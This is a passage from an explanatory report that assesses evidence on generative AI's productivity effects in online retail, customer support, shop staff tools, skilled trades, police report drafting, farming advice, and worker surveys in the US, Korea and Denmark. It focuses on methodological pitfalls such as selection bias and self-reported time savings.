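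The effect of AI-written product descriptions also depended on the original text. Products with fewer than 50 words of English description sold 6.5% more once AI had written a fuller one, while products with longer descriptions showed no clear gain. In the adverts, the AI cut phrases such as "New Arrival" that attract shoppers' attention, which may be why the new titles drew fewer clicks.

The extra sales came from more people buying, not from larger orders. Return rates and customer ratings didn't get worse, so there is little sign that the AI led people to make purchases they regretted. Infrequent shoppers responded most.

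The platform supplied only its own estimates for the other two experiments, without any measure of uncertainty. Sellers' success rate in contesting chargebacks, in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a payment, rose by 15% when AI replaced a few outsourced workers. Customer satisfaction rose by 5.2% when AI translated for support agents in the Philippines who wrote in English.

### Why extra sales are not output per hour

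Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive effects add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per customer per year. They scale the effect from each experiment up to a full year. For example, the chatbot added 27.4 cents over two months, which becomes $1.64 over a year.

The total is probably too high. It assumes that a typical customer asks the chatbot a question every two months, although the experiment included only people who had contacted customer service. Search accounts for about half of the total, and the platform tested it in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages that its old translation had handled badly. The total also includes the notifications, whose effect on sales could be zero, and leaves out the advert titles. According to the paper, the $5 equals 5.5% to 6.2% of one year's growth in global e-commerce revenue per user, which makes it a much smaller share of the revenue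 itself.

Even an exact figure would describe sales per customer, but productivity is measured by sales per hour worked. Suppose an online shop uses 1,000 hours of work a week, 600 of them for picking and packing. Better search raises its orders by 2.9%. Warehouse staff pack no faster than before, so picking and packing hours also rise by 2.9%, to about 617, while the other 400 hours stay the same. Output per hour then rises by only 1.1%. If the new customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, retail as a whole has gained nothing.

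"Sales productivity" describes the paper's results more accurately than "firm productivity", the term used in the title of an earlier version, *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*. Prices, staff and other inputs were the same for both groups of shoppers, so extra sales looked like more output from the same inputs. But the AI is also an input, and the researchers could not observe what it cost to build and run, or any changes in staffing or profit. By mid-2025 the platform's AI tools were handling more than a billion requests a day. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per request, a billion requests a day would cost $365 million a year.

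If the chatbot does match human agents, a retailer that now employs people to answer such questions could sell the same amount with fewer hours of work. Its output per hour would rise because it had fewer agents, not because the remaining agents worked faster.

### Shoppers who choose to use a chatbot

Some companies report figures far larger than the 16.3% gain. Munis (2026), in *Macy's just launched an AI-powered shopping assistant*, reports that customers of the American department store who use its chatbot spend about 4.75 times as much as those who don't, or "nearly 400% more" in the headline's words. Macy's had tested the chatbot for several weeks with about half of its website's visitors.

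The comparison is between people who opened the chatbot and people who didn't, and those groups already differ before anyone uses it. Suppose a hypothetical site has 1,000 visitors. Of these, 200 have come to buy something and spend $50 each on average, while the other 800 are browsing and spend $5 each. Half of the buyers and none of the people browsing open the chatbot, and it doesn't change what anyone spends. Its 100 users still spend $50 on average, while the 900 other visitors spend $10. Users appear to spend five times as much, a slightly larger gap than at Macy's, although the true effect is zero.

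Max Magni, Macy's digital chief, also said that users may be primed to spend more because they are looking for something specific, such as an outfit for an event. The same month, Macy's forecast roughly flat sales for the year.

Macy's may already have the data for a better estimate. If it chose at random which half of its visitors saw the chatbot, it can compare the average spending of everyone who saw it, whether or not they used it, with that of everyone who did not. In the imaginary shop, both averages would be $14, which correctly shows no effect. Dividing any difference by the share of visitors shown the chatbot who used it would give the effect on users, as in the Copilot trials.

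Randomising visitors is practical even for small sellers. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), researchers randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to different AI sales agents from May to September 2026, keeping the chat window, greeting and product data the same. This design shows which agent sells more, but a retailer also needs a group of visitors without a chatbot to tell whether one is worth having.

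On an earnings call, the American home-improvement chain Lowe's made a claim similar to Macy's, that online customers who use its shopping assistant are three times as likely to buy as those who don't (Lowe's, 2026). Its chief executive took this to suggest that such a tool "can be a clear driver in the purchasing decision". It may be, but customers who ask the assistant questions, such as which water heater fits a small cupboard, were probably more likely to buy anyway.

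### Answering customers by chat

Support agents work in text all day, so generative AI can help with nearly all of their job. Their employers also keep a transcript of every conversation. The trial evidence is therefore better, though the most detailed study comes from a software company rather than a retailer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer service agents who helped small American businesses with technical problems. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a chat lasted about 40 minutes. The company introduced its AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% for novices. People still quote the 2023 version of the study, which put these gains at 14% and 34%.

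The raw averages overstate the assistant's effect. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 of agents who never received it, but they had been resolving 2.0 an hour before they received it. Their own rate rose 25%, partly because of growing experience and changes that affected every agent. Adjusting for both leaves the 15% gain. This estimate covers only part of the workforce because some subcontractors did not consistently record whether chats were successful.

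The assistant passes on what the best agents do. Its developer further trained a language model from the same family as ChatGPT on past conversations, each labelled with its outcome, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how quickly. The developer also marked the conversations of agents whom the company rated as top performers. Those agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids time spent on the wrong problem. Few of them could write down a rule for doing this, but the pattern appears in their transcripts. During a chat, the assistant suggests replies and links to technical documents, which the agent can use, edit or ignore. The assistant suggests nothing when it has too few past examples.

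During a conversation, the assistant shows a new agent roughly what a good colleague might write. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Weaker agents began to word their messages more like stronger agents. When the software failed to offer suggestions, agents still did better than before they had it, particularly those who had followed its advice closely. This suggests that they had learned something, although agents who follow advice closely may also be quicker learners.

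A randomised trial at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, found the same pattern among retail agents. In early 2024 the company gave some of its after-sales agents an assistant that summarised the customer's problem and drafted a solution. The Tuck School of Business article *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service* reports that agents with the assistant spent less time in chats and received higher ratings. They also sent more messages, perhaps because the tool handled the routine part and left them free to deal with each customer's particular needs. The weakest agents improved, while the strongest got slightly worse, probably because they accepted suggestions less sophisticated than their own answers. The article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it supports the pattern among agents but not the 15% figure.

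The decline among top agents could make the tool worse, because if they copy its suggestions, the next version will have fewer original solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. An employer could let its best agents work without the assistant, or pay them for new solutions that go into the training data.

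In some kinds of customer work, AI helps skilled workers more than beginners. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot made the first, repetitive contact and people took over to persuade the customer. The skilled agents gained most, seemingly because the chatbot did the easy part of the job and left people the persuasion, which only the best agents do well. The support assistants, in contrast, helped with the hard part, working out what to say.

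### Staff assistants on the shop floor

Retailers now offer similar help to shop staff, usually through a phone app. But shops don't record what salespeople say to customers, only what customers buy, so they can't train a model on their best salespeople's conversations. The tools mostly give staff manuals and product information. Customer Experience Dive reports that the AI assistant at Lowe's is particularly useful to new staff, who are still learning the products.

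The most specific time saving comes from Walmart (2025), which announced a set of tools for 1.5 million staff, including one that recommends and prioritises tasks for the overnight shift that restocks shelves. Managers and team leads estimated that this tool had cut the time team leads spend planning a shift from 90 minutes to 30. However, Fortune (2025) quotes John Furner, now Walmart's chief executive, as saying that drawing up a shift's task list used to take somebody 30 to 45 minutes a day. The two earlier times may be for different jobs, but the gap between them is a reason to time the work rather than rely on estimates.

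Even if the larger figure is right, only one person saves the time. If a team lead plans the work of 15 others and all 16 work eight-hour shifts, an hour saved is 0.8% of the 128 hours worked. The release does not report how long the crew took to fill the shelves, which is the purpose of the shift. It also does not state whether the planning tool uses generative AI, and software that ranks tasks can use older, predictive methods instead.

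Walmart describes a tool that uses generative AI to turn long process guides into short instructions, such as how to handle a return without a receipt. The existing version had more than 900,000 weekly users and received over three million questions a day, or about 23 questions per user per week. If every answer saved a minute, each user would save roughly 1% of a 40-hour week. Walmart does not report the time saved.

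Lowe's also counts the questions its shop staff ask their assistant. The total has passed five million since the tool was introduced, which shows that staff use it but not that they get more done. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports the company's finding that customer satisfaction scores in its shops are 2% higher when staff use the assistant. The earlier report gave a similar figure for shops where staff use it. Neither comparison was randomised, so other factors could explain the higher scores. Well-run shops may adopt a new tool sooner, and an employee with time to look something up is probably not rushing between customers.

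Lowe's also reports that its staff can now turn a builder's photo or handwritten list of materials into a price quote in minutes instead of days. The faster answer may win the order, but it does not save days of labour, because the list used to spend most of that time waiting for somebody to deal with it. In the quarter when the company reported these results, sales at comparable stores rose by 0.6% and the number of transactions fell by 0.9%. These totals provide little evidence about the assistant either way, because a weak housing market could easily hide the effect of a useful tool.

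Announcements also tend to leave out the cost of AI. Modern Retail's *Walmart executives see the promise of AI, but also the costs* (2026) reports that Walmart is cracking down on redundant or inefficient uses of AI by its staff.

Hospitality companies use such assistants too. EuroShop's *AI becomes a digital assistant for retail employees* (2026) gives the coffee chain Peet's as an example. A barista can look up a forgotten recipe for a seasonal drink in seconds, but making the drink takes as long as before. This may help explain why so few counter staff in Bick and colleagues' survey used generative AI at work.

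### What stays the same in a shop

Software that produces text can't do most of a shop assistant's work, which includes unpacking deliveries, filling shelves, putting back what customers have moved, scanning goods, checking ages and clearing up spills. The machines that do take over such work are usually robots. Furner described a Walmart employee in Florida who had spent about two decades loading trucks and now leads a team of robot technicians. Security depends partly on staff being visible, and cameras that flag suspected theft use predictive rather than generative AI. The clearest example of generative AI in face-to-face service is Walmart's translation tool, which lets staff and customers talk across 44 languages.

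Waiting for customers limits the gain further, because staff cannot use the time they save to serve people who have not come in. Suppose a shop opens for ten hours a day with two staff, one on the till and one on the floor, and 60 customers each need six minutes of help. A tool that cuts the help to five minutes saves an hour a day, but the shop still needs both staff for all ten hours. It sells the same goods and pays for the same 20 hours of work, and the staff spend the saved hour waiting.

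On a busy Saturday, however, saving a minute on each customer could let staff serve more people and raise output per hour, if customers are giving up and leaving the queue. Better advice could also raise sales at any time of day, as the chatbot did online, by helping customers who would have left empty-handed find the right product.

A chain can test both possibilities by giving the assistant to randomly chosen shops first. Walmart, with more than 10,750 stores, was already trying its planning tool on other shifts in selected locations. It would need to compare sales and shelves filled per hour worked, separately for busy and quiet hours, because a weekly average could hide a gain on Saturday afternoon.

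## Skilled trades and other physical jobs

A fully booked plumber can use a saved hour to do another job, whereas a sales assistant in a quiet shop has no extra customers to serve. How many hours generative AI can save in the trades depends on how much of the week tradespeople spend on tasks that a program can do from text, speech or photos.

### How tradespeople spend their time

Builders who run their own firms spend less than half of the week building. Curtis and Page (2014), in *Small construction firms in New Zealand*, asked 103 builders to keep a diary for a week and got 15 diaries back. Employers worked about 53 hours, of which 22 were hands-on work. The rest went on fetching materials, meeting clients, quoting, invoicing, waiting and breaks. Employees worked about 40 hours, spent 66% of their time on hands-on work (95% confidence interval 55% to 77%) and did far less office work.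 One builder without staff spent a quarter of the week on quotes and a tenth on invoices, while the builder's spouse worked another 30 hours, mostly on invoicing.

Two British surveys estimate that small business owners spend about a day a week on office work. Gas Engineer Software's *Heating Business Owners Spend One Day a Week On Admin & Paperwork* reports 7.1 hours among heating and plumbing firms that already used its software. Electrical Times' *UK tradespeople losing ten working weeks a year to admin* (2026) reports eight hours among 167 small businesses, some of them accountants and property managers. An AI consultancy ran the second survey, so both figures come from companies that sell ways to reduce this work.

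Tradespeople on large building sites spend most of their time on tasks other than installation. *Decreasing Waste in Mechanical, Electrical and Plumbing Work* (Seppänen and Görsch, 2022) reports on 15 workers and foremen who wore helmet cameras for a week on four Finnish projects. Electricians spent 24% of their time on installation, and plumbers and ventilation fitters 15%. These shares are much lower than the New Zealand ones partly because the camera study counted preparing, walking and talking separately from installation, while a builder filling in a diary may count them as tool time.

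| Part of the job | What the time studies found | What a text, voice or camera assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work | 66% of employees' time in the diaries, 15% to 24% on camera | Nothing directly |
| Diagnosis | Neither study timed it separately | Suggest causes, explain fault codes, find the right page of a manual |
| Fetching materials | 11% of electricians' time and 17% of plumbers' on camera | Draft a fuller parts list before the job |
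| Travel between customers | Neither study timed it separately | Little, since route planning mostly uses older software |
| Quoting | A quarter of one sole builder's week | Draft a description of the work from notes and photos |
| Ordering and paperwork | Seven to eight hours a week for small owners, including calls and quotes | Draft orders, invoices, certificates and emails |

The Finnish recordings suggest that better ordering of materials could matter more than faster invoicing. Missing materials or parts caused between 39% and 48% of the delays on each project, while missing design information never caused more than 6%. The parts were usually in a distant store, or nobody had ordered them. A tool that halved the time electricians spend hauling and searching would save 5.5% of their day and raise output per hour by 5.8%. But the best-run of the four sites had no such tool. Its contractor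 moved each trade through the building at a fixed pace, and workers there spent the largest share of their time installing, even though the project was the biggest and most complex.

AI assistants already cover much of the office work in the trades. CommBank, an Australian bank, teaches tradespeople to use ChatGPT to turn site photos into a scope of work, which sets out what a job includes, and then into an invoice and an email to the client. Its sample prompt includes an instruction to flag anything that needs a licensed trade. Vixxo's *AI in the Field* advertises a voice assistant that gives repair technicians wiring guidance while their hands are busy. In the chat records Tomlinson and colleagues studied, AI seemed to help people in installation, maintenance and repair with their tasks more than it did the tasks for them.

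### What contractors and vendors report

Contractors who use AI say it saves them a few hours a week, nearly all on office work. In a survey of home-service firms reported by Cleaner (2025), AI users said they saved more than four hours a week on emails, data entry and follow-ups. ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, found in its *2026 State of AI in the Trades* that almost two-thirds of firms at least experimenting with AI had become more efficient, saving three or more hours a week. The effects were strongest in scheduling, dispatching and administration.

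An owner who saves four hours by doing the same work in 49 hours instead of 53 produces 8% more per hour, even if they take the saved time off. If the firm also has four employees, the saving is four hours out of about 213, or 1.9%. The four-hour figure is uncertain because owners estimated the time themselves, and those who tried a tool and gave it up aren't counted as users.

Some of the claimed gains come from avoiding mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a contractor named Biedekapp, who credits AI with a large fall in "recoveries", the industry's word for return visits to remeasure, reorder windows and redo work. Avoiding one such visit can free carpenters for hours, compared with the hour of formatting that a neater estimate perhaps saves. A firm could easily check this claim by counting return visits per hundred jobs, if it also had the figure for similar jobs done without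 the tool.

For repair technicians, only vendors seem to have published figures. Praxedo's *AI in field service management* reports that Bell and Howell increased service calls per technician by 53% through automated research before each visit, generative AI advice at the machine and drafted reports afterwards. Making 53% more calls in the same hours means spending 35% less time on each, including the drive and the repair. That is a large reduction to credit to software that can't drive or do the physical work. Some of the rise may also have come from new routes, easier jobs, a bigger backlog or repeat visits after failed repairs.

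Customer Experience Dive reports that the most immediate effect of field-service software has been on paperwork. It gives the example of AAA Roadside Assistance, which reached drivers five minutes sooner and cut staff turnover by 30% after adopting Salesforce's system, according to a Salesforce spokesperson. Arriving sooner improves the service, but it doesn't show that mechanics fix more cars per hour. Much of the system's work is also dispatching, which doesn't require generative AI.

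Surveys of business impact are even harder to interpret. Contractor Supply Magazine's *AI Adoption Rapidly Increasing Among Commercial Contractors* (2026) reports another ServiceTitan survey, in which 38% of more than 1,000 commercial contractors saw a measurable impact from AI, up from 17% a year earlier. The contractors may not have measured that impact. Estimates of use also vary. According to Google's *We're partnering with Screwfix to help the nation's tradespeople nail admin* (2026), 86% of construction workers use AI on the job, though only 16% get significant value from it. A software company's survey of 1,000 architects, engineers and builders, reported by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025), found that 27% used AI in their operations.

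### A trial of paperwork in a physical job

Nobody has run a randomised trial of AI-written invoices for plumbers, but there is one of AI-written police reports. Like tradespeople, patrol officers work away from a desk and write up each job afterwards. The trial, *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), tested Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon. It transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to write the incident narrative, which the officer edits and approves. Axon had publicised an officer's statement that colleagues using the tool spent 82% less time on reports, but according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates.

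The trial took place in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 42 officers to the tool and 43 to their usual method. They used the records system to time 755 reports, from when an officer opened the form to when they submitted it. They found no significant time saving, either in these reports or in a comparison of a full year's 6,084 reports.

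The planned analysis is weak evidence because its estimate is imprecise. It estimated that reports took 30 minutes less with the tool, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the confidence interval runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The team had judged the trial large enough by assuming that report times had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. The actual standard deviation was more than 500 minutes, probably because officers opened some forms and left them for hours or days.

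Dropping the longest 5% of reports gives a much clearer result. The remaining reports took about 47 minutes without the tool and three minutes longer with it, with an interval from four minutes saved to ten minutes lost. This analysis was not in the plan, and it selects reports by their length, which the tool could affect. But an 82% cut would have saved 38 minutes a report, which would show up in almost any version of the data, while a saving of two or three minutes could easily be real.

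Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so a draft saves less typing than it seems to. Officers also have to enter every witness, suspect and piece of property into separate fields, so the narrative is only part of a report. Tradespeople's paperwork is similar. A gas certificate is mostly readings and tick-boxes, so a program that writes fluent paragraphs doesn't make it much quicker to fill in.

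Later evidence on speed is mostly similar. The digital-rights group EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. The deputy chief had hoped it would save significant time, but it did not, partly because officers had to review each draft. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, quotes Adams's summary of the research, which includes a 2025 study in which another tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

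Users of a system described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), by contrast, estimated that it saved them 22 minutes, or 42%, per report, but programmers and nurses have both overestimated such savings. The paper has better evidence on quality. Experts who did not know which reports had AI help rated 113 pairs, and scored the assisted ones higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence, with no clear difference in completeness or neutrality. If clearer reports save a sergeant or a prosecutor time, the tool could raise a department's productivity even if officers write no faster.

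A contractor therefore can't assume that a tool that writes well will cut time spent on paperwork. The German nurses' dictation app did save time, but it filled in the fields of the record, which Draft One left to the officer.

### Advice during the work itself

The clearest evidence that AI can help with the work itself in physical jobs, and not only with the paperwork, comes from Japanese taxis, though the tool was predictive rather than generative AI. It forecasts demand and suggests routes where drivers are likely to find customers. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues found in *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (2022) that it shortened the time drivers spent cruising for passengers, but only for less skilled drivers. This narrowed the productivity gap between them and skilled drivers by 14%.

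An earlier draft by Kanazawa and colleagues put the average saving at only 5% of search time, or 2% of a shift if a driver spends 40% of it searching. Skilled drivers presumably already knew where customers would be, so the app's forecasts helped them little. AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* reports that many of the less skilled drivers, who stood to gain most, did not use the app.

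Manufacturers would like a similar tool for maintenance. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 large companies, studied between 2023 and 2025 for a working group at MIT. American manufacturers employ many young technicians and many experts close to retirement. Several companies hoped that an assistant with access to the machines' manuals could help novices diagnose faults that would otherwise require a veteran. When Armstrong and Shah described it, this was still mostly a plan, and the manufacturers doubted that generative AI could meet a factory's quality standards.

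The one working example from a factory company concerns software. A mechanical engineer at a manufacturer referred to as Phi needed to program a prototype's electronics and had struggled to learn from online forums, where people were rude. A chatbot answered the same questions patiently, and the engineer's method became a model within the firm. The German IT apprentices similarly did tasks beyond their training with AI's help, and in neither case did AI supply a missing manual skill.

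Armstrong and Shah did not measure output, and they spoke mostly to managers. One manufacturer had stopped trying to measure productivity gains from AI because demand, team skill and supply problems affected the figures too much. Armstrong and Shah also describe a difficulty with cameras that use predictive AI to inspect parts. A worker may inspect a part faster than the software and usually has other tasks on the line, so the company can't remove the worker even when the camera inspects well.

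Farming advice has a good record even without AI. J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, cites eight studies in which information about new practices raised farmers' knowledge and use of those practices and, in some cases, their yields. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece, cites a meta-analysis in which digital advice improved yields overall, though early text-message services in India had little effect. A chatbot that answers a farmer's own questions could plausibly do better than a mass text message.

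So far, the evidence on such chatbots comes from asking users. Digital Green, which developed FarmerChat, says in *Cultivating the Future* that 70% of farmers applied the chatbot's recommendations within 30 days. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* surveyed 450 Kenyan users, which can show that people trust the advice but not that they harvest more. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) covers more than 800 farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A third did not find the information easy to understand, even though 30% had higher education, far more than is typical of small farmers. In Ghana, the 36 farmers surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* (2026) trusted an AI diagnosis more when they knew that an agricultural officer had checked it, though checking takes some of the officer's time.

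Better evidence is coming. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is a registered plan to randomise access to FarmerChat across 600 Kenyan villages and measure yields and income. A second trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), runs until 2028. A third, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, covers 240 Nigerian villages, but every farmer in it can use the tool, so it will mainly compare ways of presenting the advice.

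Large farms may gain by using less fertiliser, but that gain would not show up in output per hour. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) compared AI recommendations with standard practice in five wheat trials and found no significant difference in yield at any of them. At one site the AI recommendation cut nitrogen by 38%, from 320 to 197 kilograms per hectare, and the yield was 7.16 tonnes instead of 7.52. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to the farmer if it were real. The grain grown with the AI recommendations also had less protein at all five sites. Fertiliser recommendations like these can be calculated without generative AI.

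### Whether advice can stand in for training

Optimists expect the largest gains in the trades to come from less trained workers using AI as an expert they can consult at any time. An apprentice could point a phone at a boiler, describe the noise and get a ranked list of likely causes, instead of waiting for a senior colleague. Armstrong and Shah set out the general argument, which economists call skill levelling. Novices gain information and help with steps they could not manage alone, while experts have little to learn from the tool. Employers could then give some expert tasks to people with less training, as a hospital might let nurse practitioners do work it now reserves for doctors. Novices in customer support gained most from an assistant, as did less skilled taxi drivers.

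Sceptics reply that a lack of knowledge rarely holds up a physical job. A worker also needs skilled hands, the right parts, a clear space to work in and, for some jobs, a licence. Seppänen and Görsch's electricians lost time because other trades' materials blocked their ladders, an obstruction that a chatbot can't clear. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes a weaker argument, that plumbing, nursing and construction remain largely unaffected because dexterity is harder to automate than reasoning. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace plumbers soon, but it doesn't show that advice can't make them faster.

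The cases that support the optimists also do not involve these obstacles. The support agents already knew how to type, and the taxi drivers were already licensed. The closest test of advice for people who lack the manual skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to do hands-on laboratory work with help from AI models or with the internet alone. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. Today's models are better, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that good instructions make up for a lack of manual skill.

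Licensing is a different kind of limit because governments can change it. In many places, only a qualified person may sign off electrical or gas work, however good the advice behind it. If AI did let apprentices wire a house safely, the gain would not show up until legislators relaxed the rules. Legislators would need strong evidence first, since faulty wiring can go unnoticed for years.

Present evidence favours the sceptics on new construction, where missing parts and unfinished earlier work cause most of the delay. The evidence is less clear for repair, because finding the fault can take longer than fixing it, and nobody has published how long technicians spend on diagnosis. A company with a few hundred technicians could settle much of this by randomly giving some a tool for paperwork only, some a diagnostic assistant only, and the rest neither, then recording the hours per completed job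 and how often a machine needs a second visit within a month. If the optimists are right, novices with the diagnostic assistant should come to fix machines on the first visit about as often as experienced colleagues. Otherwise, only the paperwork group should save time, and that time should be saved at the end of the working day.

Such a trial would need about 1,250 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in first-visit repairs from 70% to 75%, and more if some technicians are consistently better than others. Fifty technicians doing 25 jobs a week each would reach that number in a week, so a three-month trial would allow a separate analysis of novices. To test the claim about training, the company would also have to let some novices take on jobs that it now gives only to seniors, with a senior inspecting the work before anyone closes the panel.

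## Comparing occupations with surveys and company data

Researchers have not run trials of generative AI in most occupations. They can, however, use one survey to ask builders, nurses and programmers the same question. Company and national data can then help them establish whether the hours people say they save lead to more output.

### Hours saved by industry and occupation

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) analysed Northeastern University survey responses from 20,275 American workers, collected between June and August 2026. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 74% in information and technology, 54% in banking and finance and 50% in professional services, but 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality or service. In the remaining industries, it ranged from 22% to 37%.

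Half of all the hours saved go to 8% of workers, and 9% of workers say they save eight hours a week or more. Even if everyone in that 9% saved exactly eight hours and the other 24% saved exactly one, the average would be about 58 minutes per worker per week. Yet 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, so the typical worker saves little or nothing. An employer who estimates a small team's savings by multiplying this average by the number of people could therefore be far too high or far too low.

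The figures are for industries, not occupations. A billing clerk in a hospital counts as health care and a cleaner at a software company may count as technology, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of nurses save an hour a week. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, not a random sample. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, race, education and type of area, but weighting can't correct for panel members being more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education. All the savings are workers' own estimates.

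The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the adoption rates given earlier, does allow a comparison of occupations. The economists who run it ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving nothing. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the saving at 1.4% of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The table gives their figures for the groups closest to the jobs discussed so far, with averages and ranges for the four quarters ending in the second quarter of 2026.

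| Occupation group | Hours saved, second quarter of 2026 | Lowest and highest quarter | Four-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 4.8% | 3.5% to 4.8% | 4.1% |
| All workers | 2.2% | 1.7% to 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Production (mainly factory work) | 1.6% | 1.3% to 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 1.5% | 1.5% to 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Sales | 1.8% | 1.0% to 1.8% | 1.5% |
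| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 1.8% | 0.9% to 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Construction and extraction | 1.3% | 1.2% to 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Personal care and service | 0.9% | 0.7% to 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Health care support, including care aides | 1.0% | 0.4% to 1.8% | 1.0% |

Computer workers save an average of about 98 minutes in a 40-hour week over the four quarters, and care aides about 25. Even the computer workers' saving is modest compared with the results of coding trials. If they spent all the time they save, 4.8% of their hours in the latest figure, on more of the same work, their output per hour would rise by 5%.

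The gap between digital and manual work has widened. Bick and colleagues found that over eighteen months the saving rose from 2.6% to 4.8% among computer workers, stayed at about 1.3% in construction, and fell from 2.0% to 1.5% among repair workers. Newer tools have evidently done more for people who already used AI heavily.

The order of the manual and service groups is much less certain. Bick and colleagues put savings in health care support at 0.4% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.8% two quarters later and 1.0% the quarter after that. Care work can't have changed that fast, so the swings probably come from the small number of respondents. Sales workers' savings fell from 2.3% to 1.0% between one quarter of 2025 and the next. A difference of half a percentage point between two of these groups therefore means very little.

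The size of the savings is uncertain too. Respondents have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's developers got that judgement wrong, and the German nurses with the dictation app guessed twice the saving that observers measured. If one care aide in five used AI, a 1% saving across all aides would mean two hours a week for each user, well above the 75 minutes a week that observers measured for those nurses. The survey could also understate savings, because its highest answer is "more than 4" extra hours, which covers both someone who saves five hours and someone who saves fifteen. In the Northeastern survey, people who save eight hours or more account for over half the total time saved.

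### Where the saved hours went in Korea and Denmark

According to early rounds of the American survey and the Korean survey, generative AI saved 1.4% of hours across all workers in both countries. American users saved 5.4% of their hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), while Suh and Oh found that Korean users saved 3.8%. The overall savings were the same because 37% of Korean workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, compared with roughly 26% in the United States (1.4 ÷ 5.4).

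About half of the Korean users saved no time, while a small group saved more than 20%. A single task accounted for about 70% of a typical user's saving. Savings were largest in professional and office work and smallest in manual and service jobs. A few tasks took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints.

Suh and Oh attribute the near-zero link between time saved and output mainly to leisure at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time on the job. That seems to explain only part of it. A worker who is active for 36 of 40 hours on the job and saves 3.8% of those 36 frees about 1.4 hours. If all of that had become leisure, its share would have risen by 3.4 points. The remaining time may have gone to other tasks or to shorter days. Users' answers about output are also hard to interpret, because 36% said they produced less than before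 they had AI, and some of them may have misread the question.

In a further analysis published in June 2026, the Bank of Korea found that output did rise among self-employed people, professionals and heavy users of AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. Self-employed people keep what they earn from an extra job, whereas an employee on a fixed salary may gain nothing from it. This fits the earlier example of the fully booked plumber, though people who choose self-employment also differ from employees in other ways.

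In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, which are a better source than workers' memories. They used difference-in-differences to compare people who had adopted AI chatbots with similar people who had not. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large gains.

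This finding concerns pay, which may not rise when a worker's output does. Danish workers reported time savings of about 3%, according to *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a research brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO). Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected the effect on pay if employers had passed on the full saving, but if employers had passed on a third, pay would have risen by 1%, too little for the study to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output directly because company accounts were available only up to 2022. Recorded hours may also fail to show how busy workers were.

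The Danish answers conflict with the Korean explanation. About 85% of Danish chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job, not on rest. Between 8% and 17% of users, depending on whether their employer promoted chatbots, had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output. Danes may behave differently, or they may be reluctant to tell a government statistics office that they rest at work.

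Humlum and Vestergaard covered only 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers, office clerks and customer support staff. They chose jobs where effects should appear first, so their result is some evidence against large pay effects among care aides or electricians by the end of 2024. It doesn't rule out later effects, and coding agents have spread since then.

### What executives report

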